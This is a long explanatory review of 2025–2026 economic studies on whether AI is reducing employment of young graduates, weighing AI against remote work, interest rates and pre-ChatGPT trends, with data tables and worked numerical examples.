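Young workers might have jobs at the kind of firm that had a bad few years, so the economists also compared employment within firms. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI and 100 in the jobs least exposed. A year later it has 78 and 90. The method ignores the 10 percent fall shared by both groups, which could be due to high interest rates or weak sales. It measures the extra fall in the exposed jobs, which is 13 percent because 78 is 13 percent less than 90.

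The headline gap was also 13 percent. According to Chandar, it appeared only after chatbots had spread, and older workers had no statistically significant change. The comparison rules out causes that affect all jobs at a firm equally, but not those that affect only the exposed jobs, such as moving customer support abroad.

### From 13 to 19 percent

The economists have revised the study twice, and the headline figure has risen each time:

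| Version | Data up to | Fall in exposed jobs, ages 22 to 25 | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | More and less exposed jobs within the same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | More and less exposed jobs across all firms |

The last figure compares two changes in young people's employment since November 2022. In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the two most exposed groups was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

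Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms was only 2 percent lower than in November 2022, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in the more exposed ones. Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. They didn't dismiss more of them, and basic pay hardly changed.

Judging by the three headline figures, the gap grew by almost half in a year. But on the newest measure it was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by about a quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed the measure because the new one needs no modelling choices, which is a fair reason. But the older measure has also become less convincing. When they applied the original rules for choosing firms to the new data, the fall within firms for the most exposed group was about 5 percent, down from about 11 percent in the 2025 estimate and too small to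 distinguish from zero. For the second most exposed group, it is still about 12 percent. With looser rules, the falls for the two groups are about 7 and 11 percent, and both are statistically significant.

They attribute the change to better matching of job titles to occupations. The change matters more than the rise in the headline figure because the comparison within firms was the best answer to people who blamed the economy. If exposure to AI were the main cause, we would also expect the most exposed group to do worse than the second most exposed.

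Since June 2026 the Stanford lab and ADP have published the main figures on the Canaries Dashboard, a website they update monthly. At its launch it covered 25,000 firms with 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that since ChatGPT's release, young people's employment had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Over the whole period, the gap is about 18 percent, close to the figure in the study. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern, whatever it is, is not going away.

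The dashboard, last updated in October, also gives figures for men and women aged 22 to 25:

| Yearly change in employment | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Women, since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% |
| Men, since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% |

Jobs exposed to AI shrank faster in the past year than before, which fits the theory that AI is to blame. But young women's employment also began to fall in the least exposed jobs, where AI can do little, so the gap between the two groups of jobs grew more slowly than before, especially for women. The least exposed group has only about 6 percent of the workers in the sample, so its figures may be noisy. Still, something other than AI is probably hurting young workers as well. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the declines before 2024 were probably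 not due to AI, because they aren't statistically significant once its economists adjust for other influences.

### Technology firms, remote work and degrees

Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, and a young software developer would have suffered even if nobody had invented ChatGPT. Remote work could also matter, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed groups of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25:

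| Test | Gap in growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19 points |
| Without computer occupations | 19 points |
| Without technology firms | 17 points |
| Adjusting for whether people can do the job from home | 17 points |
| Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree | 6 points |
| Adjusting for degrees, remote work and interest rates together | 5 points |

Technology firms and remote work explain little of the gap in this data, though other economists disagree about remote work. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

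Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference. The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. In a second sample, of firms with records back to 2018, adjusting for education halves the gap from 18 points to 9, and the 9-point gap is on the edge of statistical significance. The economists defend the unadjusted figure by arguing that AI is best at what people learn in school. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect along with everything else that has hurt educated workers. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right, but the range runs from a large effect to perhaps none.

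The study is also weaker evidence about graduates than its fame suggests, because it selects people by age. Many Americans aged 22 to 25 have no degree, and someone who finishes a master's at 26 isn't in the group. The economists estimate education from occupation instead. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, even for workers up to age 30. In occupations where more than 70 percent have one, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference. The clearest evidence is therefore about workers such as call-centre agents and office clerks. Young people's employment in graduate occupations also fell, but that is harder to link to AI.

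The ADP sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out new businesses. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the Current Population Survey. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. Many graduates start in professional services, information and finance, so the ADP figures may be a better guide to their prospects than to the whole economy.

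### Signs that point to AI

Other evidence in the payroll data fits AI better than a general slump in office work. Employment of experienced workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and a slump would normally hurt them too.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's counts of how often people hand Claude a whole task and how often they work with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of handing over whole tasks. The effect shrank with age and had almost disappeared by the forties. Working with Claude had no clear link with young people's employment, but went with slightly higher employment among people over 40.

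Young workers' employment in exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states with the highest Claude use per person. This suggests AI may have contributed, but those states may also have more of the companies that overhired. ADP removes firms' names from the data, so the economists can't check which employers had adopted AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest version, that they can't yet tell whether AI is causing the changes. Other economists can download results by occupation but not ADP's payroll records. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab.

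### American firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger, of Harvard, identified which firms had adopted AI from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by the company Revelio Labs. The data cover about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. They searched the advertisements for keywords and then used a language model to discard false matches. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which accounted for less than 4 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of the jobs.

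Hosseini and Lichtinger used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to 2022, then began to fall at the adopters in early 2023. After six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to the other firms, while senior employment at the adopters kept growing as before. They also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, which removes anything that affects both groups equally, and again found a fall of about 9 percent. When they instead lined firms up by the date of their first AI job advertisement, the fall began about two quarters later and reached 8 percent after two years.

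As in the ADP data, the relative fall in junior employment came from slower hiring. Adopters also lost fewer juniors than other firms did, but the difference was too small to offset the slower hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data show where juniors studied, which makes this the most direct evidence here about graduates. Juniors from middle-ranked universities had the largest relative falls in employment, and those from the most and least prestigious universities had smaller ones.

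Graduate hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take soon. A firm that expects to need three juniors instead of six has good reason not to replace the ones who leave. If firms overestimated AI, they may start hiring again. But this explanation is hard to test because the data contain no direct evidence of what firms expected.

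Adopters are also larger than other firms, and a company that advertised for AI specialists in 2023 may have been changing its workforce anyway. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address this by allowing separate trends for juniors and seniors in each industry, which left the result unchanged. On the other hand, a firm whose staff use ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for AI specialists, which would make the measured effect too small.

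Even if the 9 percent figure were reliable, it wouldn't measure how many junior jobs the country had lost. Suppose two firms have 100 juniors each. One adopts AI and drops to 95, while the other hires the five people the first would have employed and grows to 105. The adopter now has about 9.5 percent fewer juniors than the other firm, but the two firms still employ 200 in total.

### Britain

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London studied Britain using similar data from millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles between 2021 and 2025. He compared firms and occupations with different levels of exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. The university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5 percent on average. Junior jobs fell by 5.8 percent and accounted for nearly all of the decline.

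Job advertisements in highly exposed occupations fell much more, by 23.4 percent. The two figures are compatible because a firm with 100 staff that normally hires 20 people a year and now hires 15 advertises a quarter fewer jobs, but ends the year only 5 percent smaller. Advertised salaries in these occupations fell by 6.3 percent, or £2,951. Average pay at exposed firms nevertheless rose by more than £1,300, because they had fewer juniors to pull down the average. A government looking only at average pay might conclude that workers at these firms were doing well.

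Job advertisements fell most for software engineers and data analysts and rose slightly for sales staff. Klein Teeselink concludes that work with customers is harder to replace and that retraining should teach it. He also warns that firms without junior jobs may struggle to develop their own senior staff, much as in Gan's model.

Klein Teeselink found that high-paying firms cut employment by 9.6 percent and low-paying firms by almost nothing. AI replacing professional work could explain this difference, but so could a few bad years for professional firms. Because he measured exposure to AI rather than adoption of it, he can't separate these explanations as well as Hosseini and Lichtinger can.

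His later work with Daniel Carey covers 39 countries and begins to fill the gap in international evidence. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that job advertisements fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, such as data entry. But employers can cut advertisements without hiring fewer people, so this is weaker evidence than employment records.

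### No firm got AI by lottery

None of these economists could choose which firms used AI. Firms that adopted it, or that employed many people in exposed jobs, may differ from other firms in ways the economists can't measure. A Danish study that asked workers about adoption found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that junior job advertisements in exposed occupations fell relative to senior ones in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

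The studies also share data and methods, so their similar results are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Klein Teeselink and Hosseini and Lichtinger both used Revelio's data. The ADP study sorts occupations by the same 2023 scores that Hosseini and Lichtinger used to find the hardest-hit jobs. Most exposed jobs are office jobs, so anything that hurt young office workers after 2022 would probably appear in all three.

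Before the ADP study, Chandar thought AI was having at most a minimal effect on employment. By October 2025 he believed AI might have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring, though he said readers who wanted proof that AI was the cause should change their minds less than he had.

Chandar would like an AI company to offer discounts to randomly chosen firms. For example, half of 2,000 law firms could get a cheap subscription by lottery. If those firms hired fewer junior paralegals than the others over the next two years, the discount would be the likely reason, since the lottery alone decided who got it. Chandar says the trial should ideally have started in the early days of AI. If most law firms now buy AI at full price, a discount will hardly change who uses it, and the two groups will look much the same.

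## Other explanations for weak graduate hiring

If AI is taking graduates' first jobs, the effect should be easiest to see in summer, when a new class starts looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for it in June, July and August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They thought this might be the first summer in which enough firms used AI for an effect to appear.

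### The class of 2026

The CPS records people's education, so Fairlie and Wu could study graduates directly. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who have left education and whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing July with March would show a jump every year. To avoid this problem, Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the four summers before it. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in any of these comparisons.

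The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* warns against relying on it alone. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who want a job but haven't looked recently, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

The survey is too small to find a modest effect, though. It reaches about 50,000 employed people a month. If one in fifty is a recent graduate, that gives about 3,000 interviews with recent graduates over a summer. If 7 percent of recent graduates are unemployed, the rate would have to rise by about one point to be statistically significant. Both inputs are rough assumptions, not Fairlie and Wu's figures. The real threshold is probably higher, because the survey interviews the same households several months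 in a row. A true rise of one point would mean more than 30,000 extra graduates out of work, and a study like this would miss it about half the time.

AI could do a lot of damage to graduate careers while raising unemployment only slightly. If half of recent graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, AI removes one in ten of those jobs, and four in five of the people who miss out take other work, unemployment among recent graduates rises by one percentage point (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2). Payroll records show a fall of about one in ten in the employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs since 2022.

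The comparisons could also understate any effect of AI. If AI began to hurt graduates in 2024, the figures for earlier summers already include some of the damage. Graduates who miss out on office jobs may also take work that people without degrees would have done, which raises unemployment in the comparison group too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, and treats this as a sign that AI isn't the cause. That could be right, but we would also expect unemployment to rise in both groups if graduates were taking jobs from people without degrees.

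Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse like the one feared by Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, who thought this class could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. The result is much weaker evidence against the gradual decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe.

### Remote work

Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home. Other economists think remote work is the main reason firms hire fewer beginners.

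Remote work makes it harder to help beginners. Suppose our law firm pays a junior paralegal $1,000 a week, and in the office she takes up five hours of a senior colleague's time at $50 an hour. If remote work raises that to eight hours, she costs the firm another $150 a week, the same as a 15 percent raise. If she also learns more slowly, the firm waits longer for her to become a senior. Either change makes it more attractive to hire someone with experience.

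Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this on records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires is now roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Junior hires have fallen and senior hires have risen.

The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because they fall mostly on the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by the share of job advertisements that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022, and again by the 2023 AI exposure scores. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. An economist who looks only at AI exposure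 will therefore mistake much of the effect of remote work for an effect of AI, and vice versa.

To separate the two effects, Lambert and Schindler estimated them together, which amounts to comparing occupations that are similar on one measure but differ on the other. The table shows how much the junior share of new hires changed after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure.

| Change in junior share of hires | Remote work | AI |
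|---|---|---|
| Each estimated alone, by state and occupation | −1.69 points | −1.34 points |
| Both estimated together, by state and occupation | −1.42 points | −0.41 points |
| Each estimated alone, by firm | −1.88 points | −1.59 points |
| Both estimated together, by firm | −1.57 points | −0.45 points |

Accounting for AI shrinks the remote-work effect by about a sixth, while accounting for remote work shrinks the AI effect by about 70 percent. By 2025, the share of new hires who were senior rather than junior had risen about five percentage points more among financial analysts than among carpenters, who do far less remote work.

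Lambert and Schindler looked at whether firms offered remote work, as well as whether their occupations allowed it. Firms that offered it in their 2021–22 advertisements later moved away from beginners by about 1 to 1.3 points more than similar firms that hadn't. The result held when they dropped each group of occupations in turn, and in each country except Britain, where AI exposure still mattered in one of their four tests.

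One reason for doubt is that Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work comes from what employers offered, while the AI scores are guesses from 2023 about what AI could do. When two causes overlap, this kind of analysis tends to attribute the effect to whichever is measured better. Lambert and Schindler checked for this by simulating a world in which only AI mattered. Even when the random errors in the AI scores were as large as the real differences between occupations, fewer than 5 percent of runs wrongly attributed the effect to remote work. But the errors in the AI scores aren't random, since AI models disagree systematically about whole kinds of work. Lambert and Schindler say they had no comparable measure of firms' actual AI use, and that they don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

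Their result also conflicts with the payroll study, in which adjusting for remote work shrank the gap in young people's employment only from 19 points to 17. The two teams' different measures of remote work may partly explain the conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for whether people can do a job from home, while Lambert and Schindler mainly used how often employers offered remote work. When Lambert and Schindler tried alternative measures, AI was a stronger explanation than remote work in three of 24 tests, two of which used a measure of what people can do from home.

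*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais 2026), a New York Fed post, supports the remote-work explanation with household data. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. The rise was almost entirely in jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In jobs that are harder to do remotely, such as mechanical engineering, the gap between young and older graduates' unemployment widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The economists estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase up to 2024, and the difference between the two kinds of job remained when they held AI exposure constant.

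They also studied one Fortune 500 company. People who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, and the youngest gained most. When the pandemic closed its offices, the company hired fewer beginners. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring young people, except on teams spread across several places. The comparison is fairly convincing, because interest rates and AI would have affected both kinds of team. But the study covers only one company, and as a reader commented under the post, software engineers' work is unusually easy to measure.

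The 64 percent figure applies to a rise of about half a percentage point. The New York Fed (2026) puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6 percent in March 2026, up from 3.6 percent in March 2019. The two estimates cover different age groups, but much of the recent rise seems to have come after the period the 64 percent figure covers. Remote work surged in 2020 and has stayed high since, so it doesn't easily explain why the problem got worse in 2025 and 2026.

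The two causes may also work together. David Deming, a Harvard economist, argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that machines can read. A paralegal who receives every assignment by message and returns every draft as a file has, in effect, prepared her job for an AI agent. If Deming is right, there may be no clear answer to how much of the decline each cause explains.

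### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them faster than at any time in four decades. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and firms can save money by hiring fewer people, which affects people starting their careers first.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses employers' administrative records to study workers aged 22 to 24. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, young people's employment fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. AI doesn't account for all of the rest, since some of the trends seem to have shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker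 suggests remote work and rising education as possible reasons for the shift.

The fall came from lower hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while the number of young workers stays lower. Suppose a firm with 100 young workers cuts its hiring of them from 40 a year to 30. Once its young workforce has shrunk to 75, 30 hires a year is again 40 percent of it, but the firm still has 25 fewer young workers.

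Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) give interest rates a much larger role in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to calculate the risk that someone in a given occupation claims benefits. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower for workers in exposed occupations than for others. The gap shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. AI exposure seems to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release if they leave out interest rates, but the effect is no longer significant once they allow rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

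Most recent graduates can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues' figures describe people who lost jobs, while Tucker's describe young people whom firms didn't hire. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that seasonal trends, natural disasters and other disruptions also affect unemployment claims, so it is hard to attribute a change in claims to AI.

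Tucker's method is also better at isolating the effect of interest rates. Frank and colleagues matched unemployment risk to the level of interest rates, which was rising while ChatGPT spread, so the effects of rates and ChatGPT are hard to separate. Tucker used only unexpected changes in monetary policy. Interest rates may therefore explain a good deal of the job losses among experienced office workers and a smaller part of the fall in graduate hiring. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, but the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026.

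### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

Graduate hiring began to weaken before firms had AI chatbots, so chatbots can't have caused the early decline. Frank and colleagues looked at more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that, months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage. These classes also got fewer well-paid jobs, whether or not AI could do them, so the weakness wasn't limited to jobs exposed to AI.

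Deming also told NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that recent graduates' advantage in employment over other workers peaked in summer 2021 and had shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT came out. It shrank by another point over the following year, roughly twice as fast as before. Something other than AI therefore started the decline, but AI may have added to it.

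Frank and colleagues list several things that were already under way in early 2022. The pandemic hiring boom at technology firms was ending, and advertisements for software developers fell sharply. A change in US tax law also made developers more expensive. A software company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers used to owe no income tax, because it could deduct their salaries at once. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over five years, so it could owe tax even if it made no profit. They call the tax explanation a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on jobs. Congress restored the immediate deduction for US research in 2025, so if the rule were the main cause of weak hiring, jobs exposed to AI should have begun to recover. The payroll data show no recovery yet.

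Their study is limited by its LinkedIn data, which end in December 2024 and leave out graduates who found no job within three years, the group that struggled most. Frank is also affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and Microsoft presumably has an interest in AI not being blamed for weak graduate hiring.

They suggest that the evidence from before ChatGPT conflicts less with the payroll results than it seems to. That seems right, since the Stanford team also doubts that AI caused the declines before 2024. On this reading, the pandemic hiring bubble, interest rates and remote work hurt graduates in 2022 and 2023, and AI may have made things worse later. This explanation is a bigger problem for studies that date AI's effect from November 2022, such as Tucker's and Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had worked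 out how to use it.

### Denmark

Most of these studies guess who uses AI from people's occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared similar workers whose employers did and didn't encourage them to use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 1 percent. A second round of surveys, which Frank and colleagues summarise, again found no measurable effect on earnings, although nearly everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots was using them.

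Data on pay and hours cover only people who have jobs, so they miss people who can't find one. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at employment by age. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found that young workers in Denmark had lost ground in jobs exposed to AI, as in the American payroll data, but that this was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged AI use. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it most should have cut the most beginner jobs.

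This is probably the best single piece of evidence against AI as the main cause. It is not decisive, because staff also use chatbots at firms that don't encourage them. Some firms may also cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest. Denmark is a small country, and the main results cover AI only up to 2024.

American spending data support the same conclusion. Humlum told NPR about a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level employment grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption. Growing firms buy more software of every kind, so AI may have had little to do with the growth. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite pattern in entry-level employment at firms that advertised for AI specialists. The results seem to depend heavily on how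 economists define an AI adopter.

### Yale's analysis of the whole workforce

Yale's Budget Lab regularly analyses the CPS. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had also not clearly changed with AI's arrival.

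The Yale result is reassuring about the whole workforce but is weak evidence about graduates. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford payroll sample. If a tenth of their jobs disappeared and nothing else changed, total employment would fall by about 0.7 percent, which a few months of ordinary growth could offset. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that overall employment is holding up, so the Yale result doesn't contradict theirs.

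### Applications that all look good

AI could also make it harder for graduates to find work without replacing any of their tasks. Before chatbots, a careful cover letter took an evening to write, and few people would spend that long on a job they didn't expect to get. Employers could therefore learn something about an applicant from a good letter. They learn less now that anyone can produce one in a minute.

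Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this in a 2025 paper on an online marketplace for freelance work. Before chatbots spread, employers there were willing to pay noticeably more for workers who had tailored their application to the job, but that preference largely disappeared afterwards. They then used a model to estimate what happens when written applications no longer carry any information. In the model, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

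New graduates have little past work to show employers, and AI also increases the number of applications employers receive. Suppose 1,000 graduates compete for 1,000 vacancies. If each graduate sends 50 applications, each vacancy gets 50 on average. If each sends 450, as one engineering graduate told NPR she had, each vacancy gets 450, and employers can read hardly any of them properly. That graduate had about 19 interviews and no offers.

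In this example, there would still be as many jobs as graduates, but the jobs would take longer to fill. This effect would raise unemployment even among graduates seeking jobs that AI can't do, as long as people apply for those jobs in writing. Exposure scores wouldn't capture it, and neither would a comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't. Galdin and Silbert's evidence comes from freelancers, though, and nobody has measured how much of the weakness in graduate hiring this effect explains.

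### Economists' own research assistants

Economists can also look at hiring in their own profession. Molly Kinder of Brookings said in April 2026 that AI could now do the basic research she used to give students and recent graduates. If many economists agreed, we would expect research assistant jobs in economics to be disappearing.

In *AI and the research assistant*, the economist Johan Fourie checked the acknowledgements of working papers, where authors usually thank their assistants. In the series that universities, central banks and research institutes publish, the share of papers crediting an assistant stayed between 27 and 32 percent from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. Among papers by the same economist, those that disclosed AI use named about 0.55 more assistants than those that didn't, compared with an average of 0.83. Most disclosures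 were about coding, data and analysis, which are the tasks assistants do.

Fourie explains this with a simple model in which AI reduces the work each analysis takes, so economists do more of them. Suppose an assistant needs 100 hours to clean one dataset, and AI cuts this to 40. If the economist now uses two datasets, the assistant works 80 hours. The paper's acknowledgments still list one assistant, who now works a fifth fewer hours.

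The example also shows why the acknowledgements can't refute Kinder. They list assistants' names but not their hours or pay. Economists who keep careful records may list both their assistants and their AI tools, so the two would tend to appear together even if AI had no effect on hiring. A paper that appears in 2026 may also thank someone who worked on it in 2023. And Kinder works at a think tank, which may use assistants differently from a university department. Still, if the use of assistants had collapsed since 2022, the acknowledgements should have begun to show a decline by now, and they don't show one.

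Other economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs in their own field. Jason Furman estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had roughly 35 staff when he chaired it. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists would come from if junior jobs disappeared. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools in two federal offices, said the tools had helped increase demand for economists.

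### Why payroll and household data disagree

The payroll study and the household surveys can both be right. Suppose that in 2022, out of every 100 recent graduates, 60 have office jobs exposed to AI, 35 have other jobs and 5 are unemployed. In 2026, 50 have exposed office jobs, 45 have other jobs and 5 are unemployed. Payroll records would show a 17 percent fall in exposed jobs, while the household survey would show 5 percent unemployment in both years. A graduate who wanted to be a paralegal but works in a shop adds to the fall in the payroll data, but the household survey still counts them as employed.

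The payroll data also leave out start-ups, and the household survey includes few recent graduates. Economists can't assign an occupation to graduates in the survey who have never had a job, so they can't tell whether AI could have done the work those graduates were looking for.

Brynjolfsson (2026) attributes part of the difference between the payroll data and the American Community Survey to the Census Bureau's recent revisions to the survey's population weights, which determine how many people each respondent represents.

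### A test that would separate the causes

The rival explanations make different predictions about which firms should have cut junior jobs. Suppose we sort law firms by whether they use AI and whether their staff work from home, and count the juniors they have in 2026 for every 100 they had in 2021. If each cause acted alone and removed a fifth of junior jobs, we would see this (the numbers are invented):

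| Cause | Office, no AI | Office, AI | Remote, no AI | Remote, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Remote work | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| AI | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| AI, but only where work is remote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The most useful firms are those in the two middle columns, which have either AI or remote work but not both. Most studies so far can't identify these firms because their data show only which occupations a firm employs. Frank and colleagues, and Lambert and Schindler, all say that the next step is data on firms' actual use of AI. Ramp and Revelio have already linked AI spending to employment, and job advertisements show which firms offer remote work.

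Firms would have chosen their own group, so the table alone wouldn't prove cause. Economists could get closer by looking at the order of events. If a firm that already uses AI orders its staff back to the office and then starts hiring juniors again, remote work was probably the obstacle. Chandar's lottery for cheap AI subscriptions would give better evidence if economists ran it separately among remote and office-based firms. Most US businesses still reported no recent AI use in autumn 2026, so there are firms left to compare. But large firms are adopting AI fastest, so large employers without it will be harder to find each year.

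## What the missing research means for policy

Economists may need years to work out how much of the weakness in graduate hiring is due to AI, but governments are already writing laws about AI and jobs. Some of their decisions depend heavily on research nobody has done, while others hardly depend on it.

### What officials take from the evidence

On 11 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said there was "no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody their job" (quoted in The Economist, *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?*, 2026). The White House was also running a task force to watch for later effects (Lee, *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs*, 2026).

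If Hassett meant total employment, he had a fair case, since Yale's analyses find no connection between AI use and employment across the whole workforce. But the data can't support his claim about "anybody." The Current Population Survey has no questions about AI, and Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, considers it unsuitable for studying groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25. The survey's results would look much the same if several thousand of them had lost their jobs to AI.

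Three days later The Economist published its own analysis of ten years of surveys that American universities send to new alumni. Between 2022 and 2024 the share of graduates in full-time work fell by 6.6 percentage points in the fifth of subjects most exposed to AI, such as computer science, and by 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth. Computing graduates were also looking for work just after the pandemic hiring boom ended, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Still, Hassett could have found a sign of AI's effect in the data on graduates.

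Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, errs in the other direction. He says AI is "already replacing American workers" and cites projections that it could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank stayed closer to the research at a Senate hearing in July, saying that the figures for young workers fitted slower hiring better than layoffs and that some of the slowdown may have started before chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

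Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, had asked for new research in a lecture in Brisbane that March. In the lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), he argues that AI makes familiar evidence harder to interpret. For example, a good essay used to show that a student understood the subject, but now a chatbot may have written it. Leigh discusses eight standard assumptions in economics and ends each part with a question for researchers.

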